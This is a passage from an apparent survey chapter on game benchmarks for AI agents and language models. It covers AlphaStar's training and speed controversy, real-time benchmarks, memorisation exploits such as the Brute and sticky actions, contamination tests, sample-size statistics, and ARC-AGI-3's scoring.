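AlphaStar runs no search while it plays. Its neural network takes in everything the agent has observed since the start of the game and chooses the next action. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the final version, from October 2019.

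The network first learned to imitate human players by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. It then trained on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The researchers also summarised the strategy in each recorded game, including the first 20 buildings and units the player made, so that they could later make the network follow a particular strategy.

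The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Random exploration would rarely uncover a new strategy. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will play worse when it first builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft worthwhile. The researchers therefore penalised the network for departing too far from human play. In some games, they also gave it extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

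Practising only against copies of itself would have caused another problem. StarCraft strategies can form cycles like the one among agents A, B and C in the discussion of Elo ratings, so an agent can keep switching strategies without improving. AlphaStar instead trained in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. An agent met each opponent with a probability proportional to

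(1 − its win rate against that opponent)^p

where p controls how strongly it concentrates on difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2, and an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays 1% of its games against the first opponent, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. Choosing opponents evenly would waste a third of the games on an opponent it almost always beats.

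The league trained 12 agents at once:

- Three main agents, one per race, played 35% of their games against current main agents and half against past players, chosen with the formula. They used the rest mainly to relearn how to beat opponents that had started to defeat them.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once one of them could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the program added a frozen copy to the league and returned the exploiter to the imitation stage.
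- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league, and the program sometimes reset them too.

An exploiter only had to find a strategy that the main agents could not yet handle, which forced them to learn a defence. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The researchers counted about three million cycles among these players in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games and at least one was an exploiter. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, which suggests that those agents were improving steadily and not just changing strategies.

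### Ten wins and a dispute about speed

An earlier version of AlphaStar, trained for 14 days in a smaller league, first played professionals in December 2018. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both 5–0. All the games used one map and matched Protoss against Protoss, although TLO normally played Zerg.

Speed matters in StarCraft because a player with a smaller army can win by controlling it better. It is usually measured in actions per minute, and earlier StarCraft programs performed thousands or tens of thousands, far more than a human can. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that its agent averaged about 280, while its opponents MaNa and TLO averaged 390 and 678. The agent also took 350 ms on average to react. DeepMind concluded that the agent had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

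Average actions per minute are a poor way to compare AlphaStar's speed with a human's, because many human actions achieve nothing. TLO's average was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined when the fast bursts occurred. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's busiest five seconds ran at 495 actions per minute and MaNa's ran at 615. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving new orders. AlphaStar's peak came during the battle that probably decided the game, when it was giving precise orders to individual groups of units.

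Korzekwa then compared peaks from the five games against MaNa with peaks from 15 games between professionals. During combat, the professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat 14 times, and it had a burst of nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. One professional won a game in which Korzekwa found no combat peak above 215. Korzekwa thought speed was probably the main reason AlphaStar won, but warned that separating combat actions from the rest is partly a matter of judgement. Five days after publishing its own account, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

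AlphaStar also did not have to use the camera, because it received a list of all the units it could legally see anywhere on the map. The 2017 environment had offered the same kind of list, and Vinyals and colleagues had described using it as "cheating" for comparisons with people. In the human games they collected, 43% of actions were camera movements, so an agent without a camera avoids many of the actions people must take. It can also control battles on opposite sides of the map at once.

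DeepMind countered with a second version that had to move a camera, which became almost as strong as the first in its internal tests. MaNa beat a prototype of this version in a live game in January 2019. That game can't show how much the camera mattered, because the prototype had trained for only seven days and MaNa had found a flaw in how it managed its units. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, noted that the agent won despite many decisions that professionals would have questioned. This fits Korzekwa's view that speed made up for weaker strategy, though professionals may be wrong about which decisions are bad.

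### Limits and the Grandmaster rating

For the final version, DeepMind consulted professional players and Blizzard and changed three things. AlphaStar could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It had to move a camera, and it received only limited information about enemy units outside the camera's view. It also acted with a delay, taking about 110 ms to receive an observation and send an action. At each observation, it also chose when to look next, on average 370 ms later. If an enemy attacked just after it had looked, almost half a second would typically pass before it responded.

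AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which opponent was the program. It reached the Grandmaster league with all three races, with ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. The network trained only to imitate people was above 84% of players, so the league training accounts for the improvement from there.

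The ratings have some uncertainty. The final agents played only 30 games with each race, and the researchers calculated their ratings with Blizzard's statistical model. When they checked the calculation on TLO's 200 most recent games, they got 6,334, while the service reported 6,336. Under the same model, the 440-point gap between AlphaStar's Protoss and Zerg ratings would give the higher-rated player a 78% chance of winning. Opponents also could not study AlphaStar over a long series, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how easily a repeated opponent could exploit it. The ranking of DeepNash, the Stratego program, on a games website had the same weakness.

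The table compares AlphaStar's actions per minute with those of human players on Battle.net. The peak is the rate that a player exceeds only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, peak | People, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

AlphaStar was slower by both measures with every race. The figures combine combat with other play, so they can't fully settle Korzekwa's criticism. AlphaStar's actions were still more precise in some ways, since it could select any group of units anywhere on the map. TLO, by then a co-author of the paper, thought the agent's control was excellent but no longer seemed superhuman.

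The most direct evidence on strategy and speed comes from training AlphaStar under different action limits. Stricter limits made it significantly weaker, so its strength still depended on acting quickly. Surprisingly, looser limits also made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed to act faster may spend its training perfecting its control of small battles instead of learning varied strategies. Requiring the agent to use a camera also reduced its performance.

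The Grandmaster result shows that an agent can outplay almost all human players without performing more actions than they do, but not that AlphaStar had better strategy than the best professionals. Its Protoss rating was slightly below TLO's, even though the earlier version had beaten him 5–0. That comparison is rough because TLO had played those games with an unfamiliar race, and the final agents had to handle four maps and all three opposing races.

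Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, poses the same problem. Each player usually controls a single character, but Goodman and colleagues put the number of possible actions at up to 80,000 at a time. OpenAI Five, a team of learning agents, beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that its matches used simplified rules and only some of the game's characters, and that the agents were not restricted to a camera view. A player who has to move a camera notices an attack elsewhere only after looking there, so comparing reaction times alone would miss part of the agents' advantage.

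### Language models against a running clock

Many game benchmarks for language models remove time pressure by waiting for each answer. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares eight other game benchmarks, five of which stop the game while the model responds. Its own benchmark, RealtimeBench, can run the same task with the game paused or moving, which shows how much a model's score depends on the pause.

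RealtimeBench has 180 tasks across six types of game: the platform game Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (running and dodging obstacles), River (flying and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). Each type has ten tasks for developing an agent, ten for choosing between versions and ten for the final test. Models receive the state as text and choose from legal actions, so the results don't include the time or errors of reading a screen. The score is the agent's furthest progress as a percentage of a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake, capped at 100.

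Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the time a model takes to answer, from action age, the time from the observation until the action takes effect. In one Snake game, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. The answer took 824 ms, but the snake moved every 667 ms, so it had already moved down a square when the turn took effect. The turn then led it into deadly fake food.

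The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI language model that reasons before it answers, and Jev, a fast decision model of the kind that played hexfolk. The table gives average test scores with the game paused and running at normal speed, along with GPT-6.1-sol's median response time.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running | GPT-6.1-sol's response time |
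|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 | 25.1 s |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 | 14.0 s |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 | 31.1 s |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 | 10.1 s |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 | 9.3 s |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 | 5.5 s |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.51 | 28.3 | 13.51 | |

GPT-6.1-sol wins five of the six comparisons when the games are paused but loses all six when they keep running. River runs at 60 frames per second, so about 560 frames pass during a typical response. In Snake, about 21 moves pass. A Snake score of 0.12 means that the model ate one piece of food in ten games.

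Jev also scores worse when the clock speeds up. Its average in Snake falls from 39.65 with the game paused to 14.98 at normal speed, 2.47 at one and a half times that speed and 1.65 at double speed. Bird is the exception, where Jev scores almost the same whether the game is paused or running. There, the model chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which continues while it works out the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest that this protects it from delay, but they did not test the explanation separately.

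Once a model responds fast enough for the game, the quality of its decisions matters more than further gains in speed. All ten decision models in the study answered in under a second on average, but their average scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. StartLux 27B scored highest and took 0.82 seconds, while the fastest model, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42. Two language models that their developers promote for speed, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, scored 5.95 and 2.44.

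Pan and colleagues also tried to use slow reasoning without making the player wait for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested other moves in paused copies of those games, and wrote short instructions. Jev then played at full speed with these instructions, and the researchers kept each new set only if it improved scores on the separate validation tasks. One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before trying to jump again. After two rounds, Jev's average test score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games.

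Practice seems to have been essential. In one round without any practice, the instructions left the average at 13.08, slightly below its starting point. Practice by the teacher alone gave 14.14, practice by the student alone gave 13.07, and both together gave 19.35. The instructions also helped other models that had not taken part, though unevenly. StartLux 4B improved from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of the gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.04 to 64.51.

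A benchmark that counts only thinking time during play will therefore favour agents that do their thinking beforehand, as AlphaStar did over 44 days of training. That makes it a reasonable test of which agent plays best in the moment, but a poor test of which can work out an unfamiliar game.

### A wargame with and without a clock

Real-time competition adds a further difficulty, because the faster player can act several times before the slower one responds. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAR, a benchmark in which language models play a wargame against each other. The map is a 15 by 15 grid of hexagons, with forests, hills and cities that affect movement and defence. Both sides start with identical forces, and fog of war hides part of the map.

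The turn-based version gives models unlimited time. In the real-time version, each model repeatedly checks the situation and sends orders without waiting for a turn. Moves take longer over greater distances, and attacks take a fixed time, so a model can't win just by sending endless commands. A model can send several orders in one response, which partly makes up for slow answers.

In each version, every model played every other. The main measure was an Elo rating that gives winners extra credit for keeping more units alive and winning sooner. The two versions tested different sets of models, with nine in common. The table ranks these nine by rating. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they act, while "Instruct" models answer more directly.

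| Model | Turn-based rank | Turn-based win rate | Real-time rank | Real-time win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 100% | 8 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2 | 81% | 3 | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3 | 71% | 1 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 54% | 9 | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 5 | 50% | 6 | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 39% | 4 | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 30% | 5 | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 8 | 23% | 2 | 73% |
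| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 9 | 14% | 7 | 34% |

The rank correlation between the two versions is −0.07, so a model's place in the turn-based ranking barely predicts its place in the real-time one. This is a rough estimate, based on nine models and different opponents in each version. The change does not appear to come from using ratings that reward quick wins, since ordinary Elo ratings give nearly the same order, with only two neighbouring models trading places in the real-time ranking.

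The number of actions helps explain the reversal. The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 492 actions per game, and the Thinking version averaged 95. The Instruct version made errors in 31% of its commands, against 19% for the Thinking version. Even if the action counts include those errors, the Instruct version would still have carried out about 340 valid actions per game, against about 77 for the Thinking version.

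Models that could see images had a similar disadvantage. Li and colleagues compared four text-only models with versions that also processed pictures of the map. The versions with pictures always made a smaller share of mistakes about positions and distances, but they took fewer actions per game. GLM-4.6, for example, fell from 178 actions to 72. In a game that rewards tempo, the gain in accuracy often did not make up for the lost actions.

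Some of this difference comes from the computers that run the models. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's strong real-time results partly to the highly optimised service that ran it, which let it reason without long delays. The same model could rank lower on slower hardware even if it made the same decisions. AlphaStar, by contrast, was tested under deliberate limits that kept faster hardware from producing faster play. Neither STAR nor RealtimeBench includes StarCraft II, where a model that took ten seconds to respond would miss 224 ticks of the game.

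## Randomness, unseen levels and memorised play

If a game always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same effects, an agent can score well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it, without responding to what it observes. Researchers call this an open-loop policy. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what the agent observes, and most game benchmarks are meant to measure this ability.

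### The Brute

Atari games are an easy target for open-loop play because the console had no source of random numbers and the original emulator started every game in the same state. Machado and colleagues tested how far an agent could exploit this with a program called the Brute, which some of them had written. The Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried. Each node is a complete history of a game so far, with every action and every screen, but the Brute makes no attempt to work out what the screens show. It works as follows:

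1. Play a game and record the points that followed each action.
2. Work backwards through the tree and give each action the value of the best continuation found so far.
3. Play again along the most valuable path, occasionally taking a random action instead.
4. If a random action leads to a higher total, follow the new path from then on.

In a game without chance, trying an action once shows exactly what it leads to. The Brute can therefore repeat a long successful sequence perfectly and use its few random actions to look for improvements.

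Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa, a simpler learning method that uses hand-designed features of the screen. Each played five games for 50 million frames. The Brute had the highest score in two of them, and in Space Invaders it scored about twice as much as either learning agent. It did very badly in Freeway, probably because random actions rarely take the character across the road. In an earlier test with a different procedure, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

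### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change to the emulator called sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the action it carried out on the previous frame. If an agent switches from left to right, the switch takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% and two frames late 5%. The average delay is about a third of a frame, or 6 ms. If the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, the emulator ignores a choice completely only once in 256 times.

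A delay this short hardly affects an agent that watches the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 1 in 315. The table shows the average scores in the original emulator and with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, original | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
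|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game and fell from first place to last in Asterix and Space Invaders. Sarsa lost at most 19% and DQN at most 11%. The version of the Brute in this experiment could estimate the probability of different outcomes, so it did not treat the game as predictable. It more likely did badly because it almost never encountered the same history twice.

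Some other researchers had begun each game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, and others had started from random points in a person's game. With both methods, the game is still predictable after the start, so programs like the Brute still do well. Starting partway through also changes the highest possible score, since an agent that joins a game of Pong late can't win all 21 points.

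Random delays affect the whole game, but they can penalise good play. In Q*bert, the character hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. With sticky actions, an agent can release the joystick before the character lands on the edge and the old action will probably stop in time, whereas a random delay makes the old action continue until the delay is over.

Learning agents can memorise too. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone tested two versions of an agent on 61 Atari games. The version trained without randomness did much worse once the games included a little randomness. The version trained with it coped better but scored lower in the predictable games, so a benchmark without randomness would have ranked the more fragile version first.

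### Winning battles with only a clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark of small battles, had the same flaw. It became a popular test of cooperative learning, in which agents train together with shared information and then each act on their own observations. The battles looked demanding because of the fog of war and the need to cooperate.

*SMACv2* (2022) tested this by training a policy whose only input was the time step. It still won a substantial share of battles on many of the maps. If a battle unfolds in nearly the same way each time, orders such as "retreat at step 12, attack at step 15" can work without any information about the enemy. A win on those maps is weak evidence that agents can handle hidden information, even though the rules hide part of the battle.

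The new benchmark generates its battles automatically and tests agents on battles they did not see in training. A fixed sequence of orders that works for one mix of units or starting position is likely to fail with another. *SMACv2* reports that its battles do require closed-loop play, and that they were much harder than the originals for the leading algorithms of 2022. The benchmark also includes a separate challenge in which hidden information matters more.

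Training an agent that can't see the game is an easy check for any benchmark. Tao and colleagues used a similar comparison to find tasks that reward memory. If the blind agent does nearly as well as agents that can see, the benchmark can't be used to tell which agents are better at reacting.

### Levels the agent has never seen

Sticky actions stop an agent from repeating a game exactly, but the agent is still trained and tested on the same level, so its skill may depend on that level's layout. To examine this, Balla and colleagues trained three versions of an actor-critic agent on one or two of the five levels in each of four GVGAI games. They trained each version for 50 million frames and then tested it on all five levels. They usually repeated the training three times and played each level 20 times after each run. The table shows win rates for the basic version.

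| Game | Training levels | Wins on training levels | Wins on the other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Command | 1 and 2 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2%, 100% |
| Aliens | 1 and 2 | 97%, 97% | 22%, 0%, 3% |
| Zelda | 1 and 5 | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Seaquest | 1 and 2 | 88%, 82% | 70%, 15%, 10% |
| Seaquest | 1 and 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Missile Command has no chance events, and Balla and colleagues conclude that the agents memorised a path through the levels they had trained on. The 100% win rate on the fifth level is misleading, because that level has more cities than missiles and so cannot be lost. When the agent trained on the first and third levels instead, it won every game on those two but none on the second, which it had won every time in the first experiment.

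Balla and colleagues also conclude that chance events help agents cope with new levels, mainly because the agents did slightly better on unseen levels of Aliens. The evidence is thin, because the four games differ in many ways besides chance. Zelda's enemies move at random, yet the agents never won an unseen level of it. Random enemies stop an agent from replaying its moves, but they don't help it find the key and the door in a new maze. Too much chance can also prevent learning. When the Zelda training levels included all three types of enemy, which move at different speeds, the agents hardly won a game even on those levels.

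The choice of training levels mattered a great deal in Seaquest, where the player rescues divers with a submarine. Divers appear five times as often on the fourth level, so an agent that trains there can easily learn that rescuing four of them earns 1,000 points. The agent trained there applied what it had learned on all the other levels. The perfect win rates are somewhat inflated because Balla and colleagues left out one of the three training runs, in which the agent had failed to learn.

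Three unseen levels are also a small sample of the levels a game could have. Programs that generate levels can supply many more, for both training and testing. Balla and colleagues say that training on generated levels works well, citing Procgen, the collection of automatically generated games that also appeared in the research on effective horizons. They studied one or two levels because developers of real applications can't always create thousands of training situations.

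Atari games have few levels to hold back for testing, so researchers change the games instead. In 2018, Jesse Farebrother, Machado and Michael Bowling trained DQN on Atari games and tested it on modified versions. According to Balla and colleagues, the agent seemed to transfer better with regularisation, techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. The version of the Arcade Learning Environment that introduced sticky actions also lets researchers choose a game's mode and difficulty level, so they can train an agent on one setting and test it on another.

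### When the game is in the training data

A language model's training data may already cover the game a researcher uses to test it. Millions of chess games are available online, along with books and articles about them. In Kaggle's exhibition chess tournament for language models, almost all the games began with the Sicilian defence, presumably, as The Spectator suggested, because people write about it so much. Researchers call it contamination when the test material, or something very close to it, is in the training data. The model's score may then reflect memorisation more than decision-making.

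One solution is to write a new game, as Lucca did with hexfolk. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. To build its benchmark, gg-bench, OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and turned each into a program, at a total cost of $1,162. Learning agents then trained on each game by playing against earlier versions of themselves. After the researchers removed games that crashed, never ended or failed other tests, 126 remained. In Prime Claim, for example, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime number earns its own value, while any other number also gives points to the opponent.

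The language models received the rules, the current state and a list of legal moves. Each model played 30 games of every type against one of the trained agents, which also simulated 100 games before each move.

| Model | Average win rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | run locally |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | $6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | $101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% | $118 |
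| o3-mini | 31.1% | $258 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% | $461 |
| o1 | 36.3% | $2,547 |

The last three models reason at length before they answer, and they won more than three times as often as the others. All seven models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably score much higher. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models had gone from struggling to win Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) puts their win rate at the hardest setting at up to 20%. The game has been on sale for years, though, so the models' training data may include a lot about it.

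Even generated games can be partly familiar, because many reuse common ideas, such as spells that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. Filtering also raised the share of number games from 20% to 37% and reduced that of combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because the winning conditions of combat games are harder to program correctly. Verma and colleagues have published the games, so future models may train on them. The method's main advantage is that researchers can then generate a new set.

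### Secret games and new positions

Other benchmarks keep a known game but use positions that nobody has seen. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the AI research group Epoch AI, contains 100 such positions. A program plays the first six moves at random, and the chess engine Stockfish, set to a random strength, plays the rest of the game. Stockfish at full strength then looks for a position with a single best move that the weaker version missed. When the benchmark launched in December 2025, no model solved 40% of the puzzles. Five fairly strong human players each tried a sample of about 20 and solved between 40% and 75%.

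New positions prevent a model from recalling a memorised answer, but a model that has read millions of chess games still has an advantage over one that hasn't. That advantage is acceptable if the aim is to measure chess skill, but it makes the puzzles a poor test of how well a model copes with something unfamiliar.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) goes further and hides which game it uses. It consists of 100 positions from a puzzle-like variant of a well-known game, again with one best move in each. Epoch AI also withholds the prompt, all example positions and the models' answers, all to make it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test. ARC-AGI-3 keeps some of its games hidden too.

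Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, examined *Chess Puzzles* in October 2026 and found that several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens without submitting a move. Epoch AI then changed the procedure so that a model that runs out of tokens has to answer immediately. Outsiders can't easily find such a problem if they can't read the transcripts. Secrecy is also limited, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the positions to the company that runs it.

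### Known games in disguise

A different approach is to keep the game the same and change its description. If a model relies on remembered positions, it should play worse when it can't recognise them. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, used this idea in PlyBench, published in August. It includes four disguised versions of noughts and crosses, which have the same game tree as the original:

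- The first leaves out the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W.
- In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so this is the same game.
- The third adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30.
- The fourth tells a story about crossing a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps.

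Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The researchers measured the share of moves that were optimal, ignoring positions where every move was equally good. They also checked how often a summary of the model's reasoning named the original game. The table compares the ordinary game with the third disguise.

| Model | Optimal moves, ordinary game | Optimal moves, numbers adding up to 30 | Summaries naming the game in the disguised version |
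|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 41% |

Two models played clearly worse when the game was disguised, while the other four did at least as well as before. Rada and Lisý conclude that faulty memory can't fully explain the models' mistakes. They point to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named the game in only a quarter of its summaries but played almost perfectly.

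The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out memory. A model that recognises the game can translate the numbers back into a grid and use what it remembers, and it may do so without mentioning the game's name. A more direct test would compare the quality of moves with and without the name in the summary, for the same model and the same disguise. A model can also work out the right move without relying on memory, because there are only nine numbers to choose from.

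Another result does suggest that some models rely on familiar positions. GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 of 100 ordinary games against the perfect opponent and gave an illegal or unreadable answer in 8. Against a weaker MCTS opponent, it drew 68 and gave such an answer in 23. Rada and Lisý think the weaker opponent's mistakes may have led to positions that are rare in the training data.

Familiarity with a game does not guarantee good play. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all played noughts and crosses nearly perfectly. In Connect Four, another popular game with simple rules, each beat a random player in all ten games but lost all ten against Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. They made only about ten moves per game before losing, while a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players. All three models are older than the current leading ones.

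### What randomness costs

New levels and chance events prevent memorised play, but they also make each result less reliable. An agent may win because it drew an easy map or because the dice were kind. The number of games needed to measure a win rate p within a margin of m is roughly

p × (1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ m)²

for 95% confidence. If an agent wins about half its games, a margin of ten percentage points takes 96 games, five points takes 384 and one point takes 9,604. Halving the margin always takes four times as many games.

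Averaging over repeated plays also raises information gain. In the earlier example, two agents had average results of 0.3 and 0.7, with noise of 0.1 each, and the game's information gain was about 0.47 bits. If each result is instead the average of four plays, the noise falls to 0.05 and the information gain rises to 0.996 bits. Researchers can therefore still use a game with a lot of luck to distinguish agents well, provided they can repeat it enough times.

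Measuring a win rate precisely takes many hours when games are long. *Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes a learning agent for Slay the Spire that doesn't know which random events are coming. It won 90 of 100 games at 30 to 60 minutes each, or 50 to 100 hours of play, yet the Wilson interval for its true win rate is still about 83% to 94%. In Connect Four, each of the three language models lost all ten games, which is consistent with a true win rate of up to 28%.

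Playing too few matches can also make luck look like skill. To check that the games in gg-bench were winnable, Verma and colleagues saved four versions of each learning agent during training. They played every pair against each other six times and kept a game only if one version won more than 80% of its matches against another, or at least five of six. The weaker version then became the language models' opponent. In a game of pure luck, any one pair would produce such a result 22% of the time. With six pairs, the game would pass about 77% of the time. Some of the 126 games may therefore depend more on luck than the filter suggests.

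Generating more games would make the gg-bench scores more precise, but playing more matches of the same 126 games would not help much. The margin of error for o1 is about six percentage points in either direction, whereas 3,780 independent matches would give a margin of only 1.5. The extra uncertainty probably comes from the choice of games, since a model may win nearly every match of one game and lose nearly every match of another.

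Researchers can save some of this effort by giving every agent the same maps and dice, as Lucca did with his test seeds. An easy map helps all of them, so the difference between their results depends less on luck. Researchers have to keep these seeds out of development, because an agent trained on them can memorise the maps.

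## How much of a score belongs to the harness: ARC-AGI-3

A language model's score in a game depends partly on its harness, the software around the model. Most benchmarks run every model with the same harness, so the size of this effect is unknown. On ARC-AGI-3, several groups have tested the same model on the same games with different harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the public games, depending on the harness.

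### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes how the ARC Prize Foundation made the games. Each game has at least six levels. At every turn the agent sees the grid and chooses one action. Nothing moves until it acts, so slow models are not penalized. The actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo command and clicking on a cell. The agent has to find out what they do.

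ARC-AGI-3 is designed to require no knowledge from school or other games. Its games use no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoid conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. The designers judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as separate programs for each put together. BALROG, a benchmark from 2024, instead tests language models on existing games such as NetHack, which the models may have read about in training.

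The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers aimed for random play to complete a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient with first levels.

The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, with a small risk of leaks because it has to send the games to the companies' servers. It keeps another 55 fully private for an annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Like the Brute on Atari, the program works only because the games have no chance events.

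### People as the yardstick

Ten members of the public had up to 30 minutes to test each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, though most people would not solve them all.

The benchmark's measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. An agent that finishes the level in a actions scores

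min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 actions scores (20 ÷ 25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. An agent that takes 10 actions would score 400%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. An agent that never finishes the level scores 0. The 2026 paper prints the formula with the cap applied before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, prints the formula with the cap applied after squaring, as in this example.

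Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that finishes only the first four levels, with scores of 115%, 115%, 100% and 64%, has a weighted total of 1.15 + 2.30 + 3 + 2.56 = 9.01 and scores 9.01 ÷ 21, or 43%, for the game. A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 10 ÷ 21, or 48%, so speed on easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

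Official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. Finishing the level at that point would score only 4%, so the paper treats the loss as negligible. A slow learner could lose more, because it never reaches the later levels.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Each level's baseline excludes testers who never finished it, and the squaring in the scoring formula heavily penalises those who finished slowly. A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, unlike the Atari human baseline, which came from a player weaker than the phrase "human level" suggests.

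RHAE counts only actions in the game. An agent can reason at any length, or try out moves in its own simulation, without lowering its score.

### What a harness keeps between moves

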